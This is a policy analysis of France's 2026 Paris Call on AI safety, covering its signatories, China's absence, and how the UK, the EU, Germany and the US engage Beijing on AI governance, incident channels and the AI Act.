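| Specific dangers | Risks to information integrity | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |
| Testing of models | No commitment | Common framework; non-sensitive results to be public |
| Reporting of incidents | No commitment | Prompt sharing of information on serious incidents |
| Duties for developers | None | Disclose known risks; be able to shut models down |
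| New bodies | A public-interest AI platform and an energy observatory | None named |
| Deadlines or penalties | None | None |
| Governments | 58 countries | Nine |

The Call also has gaps. It makes no one responsible for the shared repository and sets no deadline for creating it. Developers are to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories go no further on incidents than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Outsiders could check next year whether any evaluation results have appeared in the standard format, but the Call sets no deadline for publishing them.

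### Does it have teeth?

CeSIA, a French non-profit that works on AI safety, criticised the Call for lacking enforcement power. Stanciuc's report notes the absence of shared risk limits. Under the promise on shutdown, for example, developers must be able to switch a model off, but they have not agreed on what model behaviour would require a shutdown, so each company can still decide that for itself.

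In an earlier essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA argued that companies and governments eventually abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It wanted common red lines and an international body to check that developers respect them, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends out inspectors.

Some safety groups were less critical. SaferAI, another French organisation, signed the Call, as did LawZero, which Bengio founded. Macron said that he had obtained commitments "from all" on independent evaluation, alerts and responsibility, but that doesn't answer CeSIA's point about what happens when someone breaks a commitment. Barrot came closer to an answer ten days before the Call, when he described the Security Council meeting as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time. On that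 view, a voluntary text is a reasonable start if something firmer follows.

### Who signed, and was China invited?

Early reports counted six endorsing governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and notes that the text remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine. The French and Dutch versions also differ slightly from the Canadian one by including "verification" among the areas that need immediate results.

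Britain signed the Call after declining to sign the earlier text in 2025. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, had counted that refusal among the hopeful signs for AI safety. The Call partly addresses Britain's objections to the earlier text. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

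China's case is different because there is no evidence that it attended. The Élysée names eight foreign governments whose leaders took part, the same eight that signed alongside France. China is not among them, and the Élysée does not say whom Macron invited. An advance report, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), mentions invitations to practitioners, researchers and industry. Stanciuc correctly notes that China, Google and Meta have not signed the Call, but this doesn't mean that China turned it down, since France may never have asked China to sign.

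The 2024 declaration and the 2025 summit were both meant to include China in discussions of AI governance. When France wanted commitments on testing and incidents, it worked with a smaller group. If France did not ask China to join, that would be more revealing about the relationship than a Chinese refusal. The signatories cite the Security Council meeting, the Évian session, the G7's earlier Hiroshima process on AI and the safety commitments that companies made at Seoul, but not the 2024 declaration or even the 2025 summit statement. They also cite a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", probably the appeal for human oversight that leaders from over twenty countries issued on 21 September. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, France had not signed that appeal.

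The absence of Chinese companies may matter more in practice. Three had joined the Seoul commitments, so there was a precedent for including them. The Call's passage on stripping safeguards from open models is also of limited use without the Chinese developers of such models.

China could still sign, since the text is open, and the G20 may soon offer another route. Britain wants to take international AI standards there in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). China is a member, and in their December 2025 statement the two presidents agreed to strengthen their cooperation in the G20.

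## Could other European governments, or the EU, follow the French example?

Other European governments could quite easily copy the form of the French approach, since any of them can sign a non-binding declaration with China, but it is much less clear what they would gain. Britain already holds dedicated talks with China on AI, which France does not appear to do, and EU members have given Brussels control over the rules that matter most to Chinese developers.

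The French approach would be an example for other governments to follow if they could repeat it without France's particular advantages and if it worked independently of Washington and Brussels. It would also have to produce something that would not have happened otherwise, such as a joint test of an AI model or an emergency contact point.

France does fairly well on independence. It signed the 2024 declaration without the EU and welcomed a Chinese vice-premier to the summit where JD Vance warned against partnering with authoritarian regimes. France does worst on results, because China would probably have come to Paris and signed the 2025 summit statement anyway.

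### The case for talking to Beijing

Tom Abram, a researcher at the Foundation for Strategic Research in France, argues for European cooperation with China in the ISDP interview *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026). Climate change has long been a fairly uncontroversial subject for such cooperation, and Abram thinks AI governance should be another, mainly because misuse such as cyberattacks and disinformation crosses borders. He also thinks Europe could learn from China, which moved early on labelling deepfakes and keeps registers of algorithms and AI models that could sway public opinion.

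A narrower case comes from Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*. No government wants a terrorist to build a bioweapon with the help of AI, whichever country the model comes from, and none wants a model that deceives its own developers. Singer took three proposals from a statement by Western and Chinese scientists:

- arrangements for bringing countries' AI safety authorities together in an emergency
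- a safety framework to stop work on models that reach certain levels of risk
- funding for independent research on how to verify developers' own safety tests

He thought these were unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or to reveal what Western governments can do.

China's open models make the argument stronger. In some cases they had come within a year of the best closed models, according to China Daily's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. No government can recall such a model once people have copied it, so Europeans have an interest in how Chinese developers test models before release.

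Europeans also use Chinese models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council about an attack on his company that summer. He said his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model instead, which didn't require a diplomatic agreement.

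Another argument is that a European government can keep talking to Beijing when Washington will not. After the Geneva talks of May 2024, the next formal American–Chinese round on AI seems to have come only in September 2026. In between, France hosted China at the Paris summit and Britain opened its own talks. Stec argues in *Resilient engagement playbook*, a commentary for the German think tank MERICS, that regular high-level contact helps governments manage crises and correct Beijing's misreadings of Europe. His best example is from trade, where talks reduced the impact of China's restrictions on rare earths.

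Chinese advocates often want an arrangement with the EU as a whole. An article in China Daily (2025) proposed a high-level dialogue and a joint task force on AI governance. *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), an essay in the state magazine Beijing Review, argued that the only remaining question was where and how China and the EU should cooperate.

*China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), a report on a Chinese state news site, describes a round table in Hangzhou in September 2026. Miao Wei, a member of China's main political advisory body, called for more research on safety risks and for police cooperation against cross-border crime involving AI. Vasco De Mello, from the EU's Economic and Social Committee, agreed that no country could manage the risks alone. His committee advises the EU but cannot make commitments on its behalf.

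### The objections, and how good the replies are

One objection is that Beijing gains legitimacy in return for vague words. Rebecca Arcesati, a MERICS analyst, told Euronews (2023) that China wanted to use international bodies to "legitimise its own domestic approach to AI governance", which puts state security before individual rights. The 2024 declaration is open to this criticism because it contains Chinese phrases and an open-ended pledge on risks.

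Stec gives two examples of disappointing deals. Italy joined China's Belt and Road Initiative through a broad memorandum, saw little progress and declined to renew it in December 2023. Even a precise 2021 agreement to protect 100 European and 100 Chinese agricultural products against imitation has worked poorly, because Chinese law makes it hard to bring cases to court.

The usual reply is to ask for better terms. Stec, for example, wants deadlines, independent checks and clauses that let a government suspend cooperation if Beijing doesn't deliver. These terms are sensible, but they would apply to agreements that France has not yet made with China on AI.

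A second worry is that China can play European governments off against one another. Stec writes that Beijing has used diplomatic meetings to erode EU unity and to get governments to postpone tougher measures until after a visit. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) urged the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to organise European power rather than seek concessions for Germany. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, also wants coordinated policies, and one of its papers criticises Europeans for avoiding discussion of what it means for China to be a systemic rival.

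Talks that touch on AI show signs of this pressure. Four months before asking France at Datong to support Chinese companies, Wang Yi asked Britain to treat them fairly and to define its security boundaries "reasonably", according to a summary by MLex (2026). A year earlier, China's ambassador in London had complained that "some in the UK" risked "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. A single government has less bargaining power against such requests than the EU's 27 members together.

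But European governments can hold separate talks with China and still take a common position. Stec advises them to match their message to the agreed EU line and to explain the purpose of a meeting before Beijing can. The 2025 summit statement, which the EU and all its members signed, shows that French diplomacy and EU unity are compatible. The 2024 declaration is a worse example because it leaves out the EU.

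The objection on security and human rights is harder to answer. In a report on AI ties between Europe and China, MERICS argues that AI's military uses and the Communist Party's use of it to strengthen authoritarian rule overshadow cooperation, but that cutting most ties would be unrealistic. Singer warns that some technical exchanges on safety could accidentally improve China's AI. Abram told ISDP that the two sides start from opposite positions. European law mainly protects citizens from abuse by the state, whereas Chinese law gives the state power to protect the social and political order, so the two sides can agree on "safe" AI while meaning different things by it.

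A government can at least raise these problems in the same meeting. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, did so in Beijing in September 2023, when she called for work with China on AI governance and brought up a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang, according to ANSA (2023). Keeping the subject narrow also helps. Two laboratories can compare tests for bioweapon risks without agreeing on surveillance, but a broad declaration on AI that omits surveillance suggests that the disagreement over it isn't serious.

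### What the AI Act leaves to member states

The EU's AI Act sets common rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. The rules apply to any developer, including a Chinese one, that puts such a model on the EU market. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office.

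France therefore can't offer DeepSeek lighter rules or accept Chinese safety tests in place of the ones the Act requires. EU law also generally prevents a member state from signing a binding treaty that would affect common EU rules. A non-binding declaration avoids that problem only because it doesn't change the law. Even Abram's suggestions on labelling would largely be for the EU to decide, since the Act already covers deepfakes.

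Member states keep responsibility for their own national security, and the Act does not cover military AI or models built purely for scientific research. This leaves a government at least three useful things to offer China:

- **Research exchange.** Universities could work together on ways to verify safety tests. The risk is that some of the work would also make Chinese models more capable.
- **Model evaluation.** A national institute could test open Chinese models and compare methods with a Chinese laboratory. It would need no secret access, because the models are public, but it would have to decide which of its tests to share.
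- **Incident contacts.** Each side could name an office to call when an AI system causes serious harm across a border. This would reveal the least, and anyone could check whether the office existed.

Contacts with Beijing about AI incidents look like the best place to start. However, developers report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, so a French official would need to agree with the Commission on what to pass on to Beijing.

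### What is peculiar to France

France's permanent seat on the UN Security Council guarantees it a regular turn as president, which it used in September 2026 to put AI on the agenda. Britain has the same advantage, but no EU country other than France does.

France has also hosted international meetings on AI. Brookings, an American think tank, sees the Évian meeting with AI executives as a continuation of the strategy France began at the 2025 Paris summit. Other governments could host summits more easily than they could gain a Security Council seat, and Britain hosted one at Bletchley before France did. But a summit gives its host influence over China only when China wants to attend.

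France's third advantage is its AI industry. It has its own companies to promote, Mistral and the French-American Hugging Face, and its support for open models suits them as well as China. Most European governments have no comparable AI developer. China would have less reason to care if a smaller country signed the same ten points as France.

### Britain, Germany and the EU

| | What it agreed with China on AI | Is there a regular forum on AI? |
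|---|---|---|
| France | Ten general points in the 2024 declaration | None public |
| Britain | Practical cooperation in 2025; deeper cooperation on governance in 2026 | Yes, with rounds in May 2025 and May 2026 |
| EU | An exchange of views in 2023 | AI was one subject of a wider digital dialogue |
| Germany | Nothing in Stec's survey, which lists climate and development | None in Stec's survey |

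Britain is the most useful comparison. It held its first AI dialogue with China in Beijing on 20 May 2025, three months after declining to sign the Paris statement. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department and a director at the British Foreign Office chaired the meeting, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). China also sent officials from its internet regulator and its science and industry ministries, so many of the people who would have to carry out an agreement attended.

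Britain and China agreed to pursue practical cooperation (Sun, 2025, *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development*). They met again exactly a year later with the same chairs and agreed to deepen cooperation on AI governance (MLex, 2026, *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination*). The wording is no more precise than France's, and there is no public joint test here either. But Britain has a forum where officials could agree on one, and it got that forum without a presidential declaration or a break with Washington.

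The EU's exchange with China has been the most candid, but it has produced little. Their second High-level Digital Dialogue took place in Beijing in September 2023, co-chaired by Jourová and Zhang Guoqing, who later represented Xi at the Paris summit. *EU-China* (2023), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists AI among many subjects, including data and product safety. The concrete result was an agreement to resume another dialogue, on information and communication technologies, according to IAPP (2023), a privacy professionals' association. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton said at the time that the two sides had "distinct approaches and systems".

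More recent contacts have concentrated on trade. Ng (2026) reports in *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* that in June 2026 the EU and China agreed on a new consultation mechanism for trade and investment, with four working groups. The Commission would be the natural partner for talks on AI rules because it enforces them and controls access to a very large market. Abram cautions that officials in Brussels tend to assume the rest of the world will adopt EU rules, while Europe still depends on American and Chinese technology.

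Germany shows that close ties with China need not extend to AI. Stec, who wrote before Merz had settled his China policy, lists a dialogue on climate change and an action plan on development, mainly in Africa, both areas where German and Chinese officials already had practical work to do together. Before engaging China on AI governance, a German government would have to decide what it wanted from China that Brussels could not get.

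### Washington starts talking

The argument that Europe can talk to Beijing when Washington won't weakened in 2026. In May, after Donald Trump visited China, Beijing announced that the two countries would start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

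The US and Chinese governments both confirmed the dialogue and an incident channel after the summit, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version kept "AI". A further round was due in November.

The two presidents still disagree about rules. Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, according to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that they could work together to prevent the misuse of AI and that it must stay under human control. They took much the same positions in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of that meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China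 Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent has been more concrete than Trump. On 10 November, the day after Macron's meeting on the 2026 Paris Call, Bessent said the talks with China would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

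Progress will probably be slow. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a technology policy specialist at Cornell University, said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that each government divides responsibility for frontier AI among many agencies, which makes it hard to turn a political agreement into lasting work.

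France is less useful as an intermediary when the United States and China talk directly, and the two powers have already agreed in principle on an incident channel, which France and China lack. But that agreement means Washington can hardly object if a European government asks Beijing for a similar channel. European governments also have a reason to ask, because neither power has signed the Paris Call or publicly promised to pass its warnings on to other countries.

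Roytburg reports that China's World AI Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. A European government that wants a channel to Beijing will probably have to negotiate one separately or take the much larger political step of joining that organisation.

### After Macron

France elects a new president in spring 2027, and the constitution bars Macron from a third consecutive term. The candidates have already argued about how to achieve technological sovereignty and what part Europe should play, according to Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026). A president who wanted more national control might keep the separate talks with China and care less about agreeing on a position with Brussels, while one who preferred to act through the EU might leave the subject to the Commission.

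Macron now puts more weight on competition. In early December 2026 he called for more public and private investment in AI so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment*, 2026). This is consistent with strategic autonomy and with the EU's view of China as both partner and competitor. Such investment could also help address a weakness in Europe's bargaining position, since a government with strong AI companies and its own testing capacity has more to offer in talks and less need to accept vague terms.

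The French approach is vulnerable to a change of president because it relies heavily on meetings between presidents. Britain's dialogue with China continued when Yvette Cooper replaced David Lammy as foreign secretary. France's AI talks would be more likely to survive Macron's departure in 2027 if he first gave them to a working group of officials, as France has done with climate.
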